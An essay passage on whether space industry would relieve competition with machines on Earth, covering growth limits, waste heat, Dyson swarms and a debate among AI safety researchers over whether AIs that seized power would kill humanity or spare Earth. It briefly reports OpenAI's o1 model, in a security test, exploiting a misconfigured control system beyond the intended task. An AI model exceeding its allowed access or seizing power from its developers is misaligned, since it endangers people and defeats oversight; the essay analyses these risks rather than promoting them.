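In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a faster path that begins with AI directing human workers and moves on to machines that copy themselves. They consider whether output could double every week in the last phase, when factories build things atom by atom. Bacteria copy themselves much faster than that, so physics allows such fast growth on a small scale, but nobody has built a machine that comes close.

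The table compares growth on Earth with growth in space. It starts when lunar industry uses 32 megawatts, as the fifth generation does in Metzger and colleagues' model, and assumes that this power use triples every year. Power use on Earth starts at today's 20 terawatts. The last column gives the time until waste heat reaches 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, if all the energy is new heat.

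| Energy use on Earth | Years until space industry matches it | Years until the 1 percent heat mark |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 3% a year | 12 | 139 |
| Grows 14% a year | 14 | 31 |
| Doubles every two years | 18 | 12 |
| Doubles every year | 33 | 6 |

If energy use on Earth grows slowly, the space industry's energy use overtakes it long before waste heat on Earth becomes dangerous. If energy use on Earth doubles every one or two years, waste heat becomes dangerous before the space industry catches up. With annual doubling, the space industry would be using only about 23 gigawatts at that point, less than half of what data centers drew in 2025. With growth that fast, the space industry could not relieve the pressure in time unless someone also limited growth on Earth.

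People would have to compete for resources well before the planet overheated. Binder expects investors to bid against everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. A lunar program would add to that demand for years before it sent anything back.

### Why the change could be slow

Even Binder expects a slow start, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build more. He estimates that after AI became capable enough, overall production would take several years to double and electricity generation would take about four. Permits and grid connections, which already delay data centers, could slow the growth in generation further.

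Growth in space faces all of these delays as well as its own. *NPV cost benefit analysis of self replication* concludes that self-replicating machines would struggle to attract investment, partly because the payoff is distant. Many experts interviewed for *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space* (Goldman, 2026) think that even data centers built on Earth and launched into orbit are decades away from a meaningful scale. A lunar chip industry would have to come even later.

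A slow transition would be safer for Earth's climate, but it would also weaken the reason to move computation off Earth. At 3 percent growth, companies could keep adding solar farms in deserts for decades, at a fraction of the cost of a lunar factory. Space industry becomes urgent mainly when growth on Earth is very fast, but that also leaves it the least time to develop.

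## Whether expansion ends competition or postpones it

Even a space industry that needed nothing from Earth would help people only while it had room to grow, and only if its owners stopped expanding on Earth. Bardi makes the best argument for lasting relief, comparing machines and people to two species that need the same resource.

### A treeline for machines

In 1934, the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of Paramecium, a single-celled organism, into one flask with a shared food supply, and one of them died out. This result illustrates competitive exclusion, or Gause's principle, which holds that two species that depend on the same limited resource cannot coexist indefinitely, because the one that uses it better keeps growing at the other's expense. Gause also found two Paramecium species that coexisted in a flask where one ate bacteria floating in the liquid and the other ate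 yeast at the bottom.

Bardi expects the principle to apply to machines even if they want nothing, because people copy the AI systems that perform well and discard the rest. On Earth, the shared resource is sunlit land, which machines would use for solar panels and people use for crops. Bardi thinks machines would win a direct contest for it. In the extreme case, panels would cover the planet and nothing biological would survive.

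Bardi thinks a boundary like the tree line on a mountain could separate machines from people. Trees and grass also compete for sunlight, and trees usually win by shading the grass, but they cannot grow above a certain height, so grass survives there. Solar panels do poorly in monsoon regions, at latitudes above about 60 degrees, and in rainforests, where clouds cut their output by 40 to 60 percent. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 percent of ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people. Machines with a limited supply of minerals would put their panels where each one produces the most, in deserts and, above all, in space.

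In this version of coexistence, machines might keep land near the equator and would mine whatever minerals people have left in the ground. Bardi describes the remaining humans as a smaller, "mined out" population that lives in the temperate and polar regions, recycles the ruins of the present civilization and never settles space. About two-fifths of the world's people live in the tropics today, and Bardi does not explain where they would go.

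The line might also move. Trees cannot survive above the treeline, but solar panels still work in Norway and only produce less power. Machines would stay out of Norway because of price, which can change. Bardi's argument depends on a shortage of minerals, yet he expects the Moon, Mars and the asteroids to hold vast supplies. Machines with plenty of minerals would have less reason to skip the poorer sites. They would probably use asteroid metal in space, but they would still have reason to use Earth's metal on Earth, because lifting it into space takes so much energy.

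### When orbit replaces Earth and when it adds to it

A company that can build on Earth or in orbit puts each new data center wherever it costs less. As companies use up the best sites in one place, costs there rise until the next kilowatt costs the same in both, and from then on they build in both. They stop building on Earth only if even the best remaining site there costs more than orbit, or if a law bars them from building there.

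Suppose a kilowatt of computing infrastructure on Earth costs $2,000 a year at the best sites, close to the ground cost calculated earlier, and each gigawatt built adds $10 to the cost of the next kilowatt. In orbit, the cost starts at $2,500 and rises by $5 per gigawatt. The orbital figures are invented and generous to orbit. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026) concludes that orbital data centers are technically feasible but cannot yet compete with ground ones on cost.

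| | Total demand | On Earth | In orbit | Yearly cost of the next kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before orbit opens | 200 GW | 200 GW | 0 | $4,000 |
| Orbit opens | 200 GW | 100 GW | 100 GW | $3,000 |
| Demand grows | 500 GW | 200 GW | 300 GW | $4,000 |
| Demand grows again | 800 GW | 300 GW | 500 GW | $5,000 |

When computing in orbit becomes available, it replaces half of the computing on Earth. In practice this would take years, because owners keep running finished data centers as long as they earn more than they cost to run. As demand then grows, companies put one of every three new gigawatts on Earth. When total demand reaches 500 gigawatts, Earth has as much computing as it did before the move to orbit, and at 800 gigawatts it has 50% more.

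People on Earth are still better off than if all 800 gigawatts were on the ground. But without computing in orbit, demand might never have reached 800 gigawatts, since the next kilowatt would have cost $10,000 a year. Some of the computing in orbit therefore exists only because orbit made it cheaper.

The result depends heavily on how orbital costs change with scale. If they stayed at $3,000 no matter how much companies built, Earth would stay at 100 gigawatts and all further growth would go to space, which is roughly what Bardi predicts. If they fell below $2,000, nobody would build on Earth. Mass production and lunar factories could lower orbital costs, but crowded orbits and shortages of chips or launch sites could raise them. Nobody has built enough in orbit to know which effect would be stronger.

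A legal limit could also hold computation on Earth at 100 gigawatts. With total demand at 500, the other 400 would go to orbit, where the next kilowatt would cost $4,500 a year instead of $3,000 on Earth. Anyone who evaded the limit would save about $1.5 billion a year per gigawatt, and the saving would grow with demand.

Under current forecasts, computing in orbit looks more like an addition to computing on Earth than a replacement for it. Marcy reports that global power demand from AI could eventually approach one terawatt. Even with SpaceX's full constellation in orbit, about 880 gigawatts would remain on Earth, or 16 times what all the world's data centers drew in 2025.

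### What the American frontier did for settled regions

Economic historians have long debated whether new land in the American West relieved competition in the places settlers left. In 1893, Frederick Jackson Turner published an essay on the importance of the frontier, and other historians took from his work the idea that the frontier was a "safety valve" for crowded eastern cities. Critics replied that few city workers could afford to move west and farm. In 1945, one of them published a "post mortem" on the theory.

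Murphy and Zellner (1959), in *Sequential Growth, the Labor-Safety-Valve Doctrine and the Development of American Unionism*, were among the economists who revived the safety-valve doctrine. These economists argued that it hardly matters who moved, because any migration from East to West must have left eastern wages higher than they would otherwise have been, unless the two regions' markets were completely separate. That view largely won the debate, according to Ferrie (1997), in *Migration to the Frontier in Mid-Nineteenth Century America*.

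Ferrie also checked who moved by finding 4,938 men in both the 1850 and 1860 censuses. Unskilled workers from the largest cities were overrepresented among the men who went west, although the sample contained few of them. Men who moved gained about 45 percent more real estate wealth than similar men who stayed. The benefit seems to have faded quickly, since in a smaller sample from the 1860s, fewer men moved and the 16 who did lost real estate wealth on average.

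The evidence on land prices is stronger and covers more countries. *The Heckscher-Ohlin Model between 1400 and 2000* (O'Rourke and Williamson, 1999) reports that the real value of farmland fell by more than half in Britain between 1870 and 1910, as cheap grain arrived from overseas. Over the same period, it rose by more than 250 percent in the United States and 400 percent in Australia. New land made old land less scarce, but the new land soon became expensive too. *Land, Labor and the Wage-Rental Ratio*, which O'Rourke and Williamson wrote with Alan Taylor, includes the disappearance of the frontier among the causes of these changes.

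Europeans had known about the Americas since 1492, but O'Rourke and Williamson found that overseas land began to affect English wages and rents only in the 1820s. Before then, bulky goods like grain cost too much to ship. Governments could also limit the effect. In France, Germany and Spain, which taxed imported grain, wages rose relative to land rents only about a third as fast as in Britain and other countries with freer trade.

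Orbital computing could work in a similar way. Satellites can send their results down cheaply by laser, so if launch and manufacturing also became cheap, sites for data centers on Earth would lose some of their value. That would bring relief to a town whose land and power developers want. But British farmers kept farming most of their land after its price fell, so the history is much better evidence that land on Earth would become cheaper than that machines would leave. The relief in that history also went to settlers and Europeans, and it came partly from taking Native Americans' land.

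### Thirty-one doublings

The Sun's output is 2.2 billion times what Earth intercepts, but a quantity that keeps doubling grows by that factor in only 31 doublings. The time this takes is:

t = ln(2.2 × 10<sup>9</sup>) / ln(1 + g)

Here g is the yearly growth rate, so 3 percent is 0.03. The table shows how long it would take, from three starting points, for machines to need the Sun's whole output.

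| Growth rate | From all the sunlight Earth intercepts | From all human energy use today | From data centers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 730 years | 1,035 years | 1,230 years |
| 14% a year | 164 years | 233 years | 278 years |
| Doubling every year | 31 years | 44 years | 53 years |

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) similarly calculate in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that, at 15 percent annual growth, moving from Earth's own limits to the whole output of the Sun adds only about 133 years. Their dates for reaching these limits are probably too early, because they apply AI's growth rate to all human energy use from the start. Data centers account for less than 0.3 percent of that energy, and growing at 15 percent a year, they would need about 40 years to match the total.

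Competition for sunlight could return well before machines capture all of the Sun's light. Suppose they build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, inside Earth's orbit. If the swarm captured 1 percent of the Sun's light evenly in all directions, it would dim the sunlight reaching Earth by 1 percent, enough to cool the climate noticeably. It would still have to double nearly seven times to capture all the light. Its builders could prevent the dimming by leaving a gap that lets sunlight reach Earth.

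Having room in space also does not by itself limit how much energy machines use on Earth. If nine-tenths of their energy use is in space and that share stays constant, their use on Earth still grows as fast as the total. It reaches any given limit, such as the waste-heat limit, only 3.3 doublings later than if every machine had stayed on Earth. That is a delay of 78 years at 3 percent annual growth, or a little over three years if energy use doubles annually. The relief lasts only if Earth's share keeps shrinking or its total stops growing.

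### The last eighth

Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, apply the same arithmetic to materials. They propose that, as long as growth is exponential, people should use no more than an eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials, because three more doublings would use up everything.

"How Much of the Solar System Should We Leave as Wilderness?" uses iron as its main example. World iron output grew about a thousandfold between 1800 and 1994, doubling roughly every 20 years. An eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known reserves, but a millionfold increase takes only 20 doublings. At 3.5 percent annual growth, a space industry would use up that eighth in 400 years and the rest in another 60. The 400 years start when mining in space matches today's iron mining on Earth, which may be a long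 time from now.

Large errors in the estimate of reserves hardly change the result. The four largest asteroids hold about 60 percent of the belt's metal. Leaving them out cuts the eighth from about 1.5 million times Earth's reserves to about 600,000, but brings the date forward by only about 26 years. Finding more material doesn't delay the date much either. Elvis and Milligan calculate that the Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune with perhaps ten times the asteroid belt's resources, would add about 60 years. The Oort cloud, a much more distant collection of comets, would add about 80.

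"How much of the Solar System should we leave as wilderness?" proposes limiting use to an eighth of the solar system's resources because people tend to notice exponential growth late and need time to change an economy that depends on it. An earlier threshold would give more warning, but small errors in the growth rate would make the predicted date of exhaustion unreliable, and people might dismiss the warning. The choice of an eighth assumes growth rates similar to those of the past two centuries. If machines doubled their industry every year, going from an eighth to full use would take three years instead of 60.

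The limit on materials is less strict than the limit on sunlight, because machines can recycle metal but can use sunlight only once. Elvis and Milligan would also drop the restriction if growth stopped being exponential. But the same three doublings apply to energy, so at 3 percent annual growth, a swarm that used an eighth of the Sun's light would be using all of it in about 70 years.

### Why other stars would not be enough

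Machines that had used up the Sun's output could spread to other stars, but no faster than light. After t years, everything they could have reached lies inside a sphere with this volume:

V = (4/3)π(ct)<sup>3</sup>

Expansion cannot go faster than light, so after t years it can reach only the stars within a sphere t light-years in radius. The number of stars inside rises at most as the cube of time, so doubling the time gives at most eight times as many. The sphere's percentage growth keeps slowing, because its volume grows at a rate of 3/t, which is 3 percent a year after 100 years but only 0.3 percent after 1,000. An economy that grows at any constant percentage rate must eventually outgrow it.

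The growth rate therefore sets the largest distance at which expansion can keep up:

R = 3c/r

Here r is the continuous growth rate, which is close to the yearly percentage when growth is slow. At 3 percent growth, the limit is about 100 light-years. With annual doubling, it is 4.3 light-years, roughly the distance to the nearest star, so other stars would provide almost no relief.

The engineer Colin McInnes called this limit the "light cage." *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) reports his result that a civilization with 1 percent growth reaches a limit of 300 light-years after 8,000 years. At a twentieth of the speed of light, the limit shrinks to 15 light-years and the civilization reaches it after 7,000 years, so faster ships delay it by only about 1,000 years.

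McInnes started with a sphere the size of Earth and counted the empty space between stars as room, which makes the time look longer. Nachtrieb and Smith started from present energy use and counted starlight. Their figures give about 4,400 years at 1 percent growth, 1,300 at 3 percent and 240 at 15 percent. Stars other than the Sun account for only about 320 of the years at 3 percent and 33 of those at 15 percent. Rival groups racing outward might also use much of what they reached for the race itself, a problem that *Space races* discusses.

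### Whether growth would last that long

Growth need not end in disaster. McInnes thought a civilization that hit the limit would either collapse or agree to slow down, according to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014). Growth could also level off long before then. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) applies the light-speed limit to various population forecasts. The population reaches the limit around the year 2500 in the fastest-growing forecasts, but never reaches it in those with declining growth.

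Human population growth has slowed since the 1960s, though no physical limit forced it to. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow AI's growth too, including higher energy prices and a shortage of human-written text for training. These are good reasons to doubt that AI will keep growing at its present rate for decades, but weaker reasons to expect its growth to stop permanently.

Every owner of machines would also have to slow down. Suppose the owners of 99 percent of the machine economy stopped growing, while the other 1 percent kept growing at 14 percent a year. The smaller group's holdings would equal everyone else's in 35 years. Population growth slowed because billions of parents each decided to have fewer children, but a few owners of self-copying factories could keep machine growth going by themselves.

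More efficient computers would help by doing more work with the same energy. The gap between present chips and the Landauer limit leaves room for ten or more doublings of computation on the same power, and reversible computers could add more, but efficiency also has limits. *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2020) quotes an estimate that computers improving at the pace of Moore's law, the rapid doubling of chip performance, would reach the ultimate limits of physics within 250 years. It also cites a calculation by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman that no civilization could keep doubling its processing power for more than 600 years, even if it spread at the speed of light. Efficiency can also increase total energy use, since people buy more computing when it gets cheaper.

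*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues instead that fundamental physical limits are too far away to prevent explosive growth this century. Such growth does seem able to begin within those limits, but it may not continue for long. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach the Sun's whole output in 44 years.

Even a temporary solution could be very valuable. If energy use grew 3 percent a year, it would take 730 years to go from using all the sunlight that reaches Earth to using the Sun's whole output. Elvis and Milligan ask people to consider those who will live within about the next 500 years, because effects beyond some point become too hard to predict. By that standard, 730 years of relief is nearly as good as permanent relief, provided that the growth happens away from Earth.

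With annual doubling, the same room for growth lasts 31 years. That might still be long enough for people to agree on a limit, but Elvis and Milligan expect restrictions to be much easier to adopt early, before powerful interests depend on further growth.

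## Whether an AI economy would spare Earth

An AI economy that could get everything it needed in space might still use Earth. In 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued that the size of the solar system gives machines no reason to leave Earth alone. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had given the main reply a year earlier. He argued that sparing humans would take so few resources that even a very slight concern for them would be enough.

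### The price of Earth's sunlight

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, considers a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so the AI would give up only that fraction by leaving Earth its sunlight.

The same share of $170 billion, the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is about $77. Arnault wouldn't notice losing $77, but he wouldn't send it to a stranger who asked unless he had a reason to want to. A superintelligence that didn't care about people would have no reason to want to spare Earth.

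Readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77. But he chooses the causes, which is Yudkowsky's point. A better objection is that Arnault could not afford to give $77 to everyone, since that would cost over $600 billion for 8 billion people, whereas a superintelligence would have only one Earth to spare. Another reader answered that a superintelligence might have many other claimants, such as every earlier generation of AI. Whether humans come ahead of them depends on what the superintelligence cares about.

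People could try to trade for the sunlight. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, one needs 26 hours and the other 50. If they specialize and trade, they need 25 and 45. But this shows only that trading is better than working alone, not that it is better than taking the other country's land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay, and owners sent many to slaughter. To keep Earth's sunlight by trade, people would have to make something the machines valued more than what the machines could make with that sunlight.

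Taking things by force also uses up resources. One reader pointed out that the United States could easily invade Costa Rica, but would gain less than it spent. Others replied that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone before anyone fought back, so it would use up almost nothing. The argument that machines would take things rather than trade for them is therefore much stronger for machines with overwhelming power than for the first ones able to run their own factories.

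The argument also depends on machines wanting nearly all of the Sun's light rather than a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky expects companies to build such machines because persistent AIs are more profitable. As an example of persistence, he cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control system, started the program itself and made it output the answer. He adds that even a lazy AI might build a hardworking one to do its job.

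AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, gave away points late in games it was sure to win, because its developers had trained it only to win, regardless of the margin. An AI that could fully meet its goals would likewise have little use for the last billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky replies that an AI with a hundred goals would probably have at least one that a little more energy would always help it meet. This is plausible but speculative, since nobody has built such an AI.

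### Using Earth as well as space

Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) makes the simpler point that a machine can use both Earth and the Sun. An indifferent machine would harvest living things for fuel whenever they held more energy than it took to collect them, no matter how much energy was available elsewhere.

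Burning the biosphere would yield little energy compared with the Sun's output, though. Soares recalls that burning a square meter of it yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, which is roughly right for land. All living things together contain about 550 billion tons of carbon, and burning them would release some 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules. That is over 30 years of present human energy use, so it could matter to a young machine economy, but the Sun puts out the same amount in about 50 microseconds.

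Soares also thinks a superintelligence would see people as a threat, because anyone who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them might be easier than watching them forever. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on the economics of advanced AI, replied that guarding people would take few resources, because several superintelligent AI guards per person would not use much more energy than the people themselves.

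An AI might also use Earth's resources because sparing them would delay its expansion into space. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI would start out on Earth, where the oceans could cool its computers and the ground could supply material for space probes. If it held back from using them, it would reach other galaxies later, and by then the expansion of the universe would have carried some of them out of reach.

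This argument fits what is known about industrial growth better than the one about sunlight does, because machines would reach Earth's waste-heat limit long before they could surround the Sun.

### Dark, frozen or too hot

According to *Dyson Spheres* (2020), the physicist Freeman Dyson, who proposed Dyson swarms in 1960, called a solid shell "mechanically impossible". If a swarm inside Earth's orbit captured all of the Sun's light, Earth would go dark, but its temperature is harder to predict. Soares writes that the biosphere would freeze over, while the book's online material warns that infrared from the panels would cook Earth. Both can be right because they describe different arrangements.

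A swarm that runs computers has to radiate nearly all the energy it collects. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) calculates that a full sphere emits the same total power as its star, whatever the sphere's size. If the swarm radiated evenly in all directions, a surface at Earth's distance facing the Sun would still receive 1,361 watts per square meter, but as infrared.

Earth would handle infrared differently from sunlight. It reflects about 30 percent of sunlight but would absorb nearly all of the infrared. Greenhouse gases, however, would stop keeping the surface warm. They let sunlight in and slow the escape of infrared, but they would block the swarm's infrared on its way in about as much as Earth's on its way out. A simple energy balance includes both effects:

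σT<sup>4</sup> = 1.64 S + I

- σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant and T is the surface temperature in kelvin.
- S is the sunlight Earth absorbs, averaged over its whole surface, which is about 238 watts per square meter today.
- I is the infrared it absorbs from the swarm, averaged in the same way.
- The factor 1.64 is the strength of today's greenhouse effect, which applies only to sunlight.

| Arrangement | S | I | Surface temperature |
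|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 238 | 0 | 15 °C |
| Full swarm inside Earth's orbit | 0 | 340 | 5 °C |
| Same swarm, infrared aimed away from Earth | 0 | 0 | below −200 °C |
| Same swarm with a gap for sunlight | 238 | 340 | 64 °C |
| Gap for sunlight, infrared aimed away | 238 | 0 | 15 °C |

These temperatures are rough estimates. The model ignores the fact that greenhouse gases absorb some wavelengths much more than others, and it leaves out changes in clouds, ice and water vapor. Extra water vapor would make the 64 °C case even hotter.

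If a full swarm left no gap for sunlight, Earth would be cold but not frozen solid. Plants would die for lack of light, and most other life with them. Earth would freeze completely only if the swarm's heat went elsewhere or if machines took the Sun apart, a possibility Soares also mentions. It would cook if machines left a gap for sunlight but did nothing about the swarm's infrared, because Earth would receive roughly twice its present power.

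Infrared also makes a small swarm less harmful by offsetting most of the cooling from lost sunlight. If a swarm captured 1 percent of the Sun's light, the dimming alone would cool Earth by about 0.7 °C before feedbacks, but the swarm's infrared would reduce that cooling to about 0.1 °C.

Machines could also build the swarm outside Earth's orbit, where it wouldn't block Earth's sunlight. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) calculates that only this arrangement would let life on Earth continue while keeping the panels cool enough to work well. But the sphere would warm everything inside it. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports Peters's result for a large full sphere as 140 °C of warming, while the simple balance above gives about 44 °C for a perfectly black sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. Either amount would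 kill nearly everything on Earth's surface. Peters's figure is probably higher because his panels absorb only part of the light, so more of it stays trapped inside the sphere.

Peters proposes a partial swarm as a compromise. At 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, it would cover 22 percent of the sphere, turn 4 percent of the Sun's output into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 °C. It would need 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. The swarm would supply about 90 million times as much power as all the sunlight Earth intercepts. But its owners would leave more than three-quarters of the Sun's light uncollected, a far larger loss than the one in Yudkowsky's calculation.

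### Keeping a gap open

A gap in the swarm that gives Earth normal sunlight would have to be much bigger than Earth, because the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth. Halfway between them, the light headed for Earth fills a beam about 700,000 kilometers across. A gap that size would be about 5.5 millionths of a swarm at that distance, some 12,000 times the share in Yudkowsky's calculation. The equivalent share of Arnault's wealth would be about $935,000 instead of $77. Machines could recover most of the lost light by placing more collectors farther out to catch what misses Earth.

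The gap would also have to move, because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does. A collector at half of Earth's distance from the Sun, orbiting in the same plane as Earth, would circle the Sun every 129 days and pass between Earth and the Sun about every 200 days. It could avoid shading Earth without changing its orbit by turning edge-on to the Sun for the roughly seven hours each crossing takes.

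The infrared is harder to deal with. About a quarter of a swarm at that distance would face Earth at any time, and nearly all of those collectors would have to shield their radiators or point them elsewhere, though each would lose very little by doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that machines could probably preserve Earth in this way, but say it would take effort.

How much extra effort depends on how organized the swarm already is. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) shows that collectors on random orbits would often shade one another. If their total area is τ times that of the sphere they orbit on, they capture this share of the light:

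captured share = 1 − e<sup>−τ</sup>

Without planning, collectors with the same total area as the sphere would capture 63 percent of the light, and capturing 99 percent would take 4.6 times that area. Machines that coordinated well enough to capture nearly all the light without much extra area could, with little more work, keep a gap open to let sunlight reach Earth. But *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* suggests that a swarm might grow without central planning, as many independent groups each added collectors for themselves, and then nobody would be responsible for keeping the gap open.

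### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied in the comments on Soares's essay. He thought an AI takeover had about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, but considered 99 percent far too high. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. He thought keeping Earth livable during rapid growth might slow an AI down by about a month. He considered the energy in living things negligible, and thought a moderately advanced machine civilization could protect itself from people using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

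When sparing humans would take so few resources, even a faint preference for or against their survival would matter more than those resources. Christiano put a trillionth of humanity's income at $100 a year, and people already spend far more than that on goals like protecting the environment or honoring gods they doubt exist. He thought that AIs would probably have messy preferences too, and that there were many ways they could care a little about the civilization that made them. He could imagine a 50 percent chance that they wouldn't care at all, but not a 90 percent chance.

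Christiano did not think this made people safe. He listed three likelier causes of mass death than indifference:

- AIs fighting one another might take resources from people, or wreck the environment, to gain a few days on a rival.
- An AI too weak to be sure of winning might kill people, or threaten to, while taking power.
- An AI might want something incompatible with human life, such as turning Earth in particular into a giant data center, or might be too impatient to wait.

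He also considered the damage from rapid industrialization both likelier and more important than a Dyson sphere.

Shulman agreed with Christiano's comment "approximately in full." He added that an AI might keep people alive for trade or science, or because it was unsure how other powerful beings would react if it killed them. He also objected to how Soares presented the risk. He argued that most people care more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies, so anyone predicting their deaths needs good evidence for that specific claim.

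Soares replied that he had meant to explain only why a completely indifferent AI would kill people, and he added a line to the essay to make this clear. He did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage. He found it moderately likely that an AI would care a bit about something like humans. But he expected such an AI to replace people with an improved version that it had designed, which he counted as killing them. He compared this to humans who preserve nature but might remove the suffering of wild animals and end up with something quite different. He also said he could not confidently rule out a small future for humanity, perhaps on a converted asteroid or in an alien zoo.

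Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Yudkowsky says his essay argues only against the claim that the solar system's size protects people from AIs that don't care about them, and Christiano's reply doesn't depend on that claim. Earth would be lost in the way Yudkowsky describes only if the AIs had no concern for people, or the wrong kind, and no one could make them pay for what they took. Christiano is right only if some concern for actual living people survives training and self-improvement, and the AIs are free to act on it.

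### What a month is worth

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) makes it possible to estimate the loss from delay. As the universe expands, the part of it that anything leaving Earth could ever reach shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year. The table compares this loss with the other losses from sparing people or Earth.

| What the machines give up | Share lost |
|---|---|
| Food energy for 8 billion people | 2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> of the Sun's output |
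| One month's delay | 1.7 × 10<sup>−11</sup> of the reachable universe |
| One year's delay | 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the reachable universe |
| Earth's sunlight | 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's output |
| Three years' delay | 6 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the reachable universe |
| A simple gap in a swarm halfway to the Sun | 5.5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> of the swarm's output |

Yudkowsky and Soares put humanity's food energy at 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts per person. Growing the food under lamps might take a hundred times as much power, which would still be a tiny share.

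Most of these losses fall within Christiano's range of a billionth to a trillionth. In the long run, delay would matter more than sunlight to an AI that wanted to settle other galaxies, because the Sun is one of at least 10<sup>21</sup> stars within reach.

Ord concludes that there is little reason to rush. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the spacecraft's speed, or the chance of success, by one part in 5 billion. An AI that planned carefully might therefore wait years for its own reasons, and could spare Earth during that time without any further loss.

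In absolute terms, a year's delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, so a month's delay loses about a quarter of a galaxy, or tens of billions of stars. Whether an AI would accept that loss depends on how its concern for people works.

### How slight concern could fail

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has made the most detailed estimates. In a 2023 comment on Soares's essay, he gave a 50 percent chance that AIs that had taken power would kill more than 99 percent of people, and about a one-in-three chance that they would kill everyone. He later lowered the first figure to about 20 percent. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025), which he calls "low-effort notes", he estimated that about half of all people would die on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. All of these figures assume that AIs have already seized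 nearly all power against their developers' intentions.

Part of the estimate concerns what AIs would give up by sparing people. Greenblatt gave an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. Together, these imply about a 68 percent chance that slight concern would save most people from industrial growth. A reader of Redwood Research's copy of the essay put the chance of any such motive at no more than 15 percent, which would cut the 68 percent to 12 percent or less. Nobody has data that could settle which estimate is closer to the truth.

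Much of Greenblatt's 85 percent estimate rests on AIs trading with others rather than on kindness. An AI might keep people alive because it expected to meet aliens who would reward it for doing so. It might also make an "acausal" trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each do what the other wants because each expects the other to reason the same way. Critics replied that these trading partners might prefer something else, such as frozen humans or digital copies. In a later comment, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would care enough about people for their own reasons at only about 35 percent. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill most people from 25 to about 35 percent.

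Another reader questioned the step from caring slightly to giving up a small share of resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will spend the whole grocery budget on peaches rather than 1 percent of it on apples. In the same way, an AI might prefer a universe with people to one without them, but still choose an extra galaxy over people every time. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of concern, a willingness to give up a little to respect beings that already exist. People often have this kind of concern. Most would not destroy an alien civilization to gain one more galaxy, even if they had big plans for that galaxy.

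Whether an AI that cares a little about people would spare Earth depends mainly on how it values them. An AI that adds up the value of everything it could build would compare Earth with a quarter of a galaxy, and would probably not spare Earth. An AI that treated existing people as having a claim to their home would hardly notice what it gave up by sparing Earth.

Even an AI with the right kind of concern for people might not preserve Earth. If it cared only a little, it might build shelters for them and then boil the oceans. Greenblatt ranks three options by how much the AI would have to give up. Preserving Earth would require the most, keeping people alive in shelters less, and running them as digital copies the least. He thinks moving people into shelters would probably delay the machines by less than a month, while leaving Earth intact and growing mainly in space would probably delay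 them by less than a year, and by three years at most.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a gentler version, in which slightly caring AIs give people good lives on a tiny share of the universe's resources and keep the rest permanently. It argues that AIs trained on human writing might spare people, just as most humans would not want to wipe out a civilization of intelligent octopuses if they could save it safely and with few resources. Critics pointed to the indigenous peoples and animal species that humans have destroyed. In the comments, its author also suggests that digitizing everyone might be the most efficient option, because industry on Earth could start growing immediately. People would survive in that future but the biosphere would not, so it would not support the claim that machines will leave Earth alone.

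### Rivals in a hurry

A single AI, or a group that acts together, would lose little by waiting, but competing AIs would each lose much more. If two machine economies start out equal and have the same doubling time T, one that pauses for a time D falls behind by a factor of 2<sup>D/T</sup>. The table shows the paused economy's share of the combined total.

| Doubling time | After a two-day pause | After a one-month pause | After a one-year pause |
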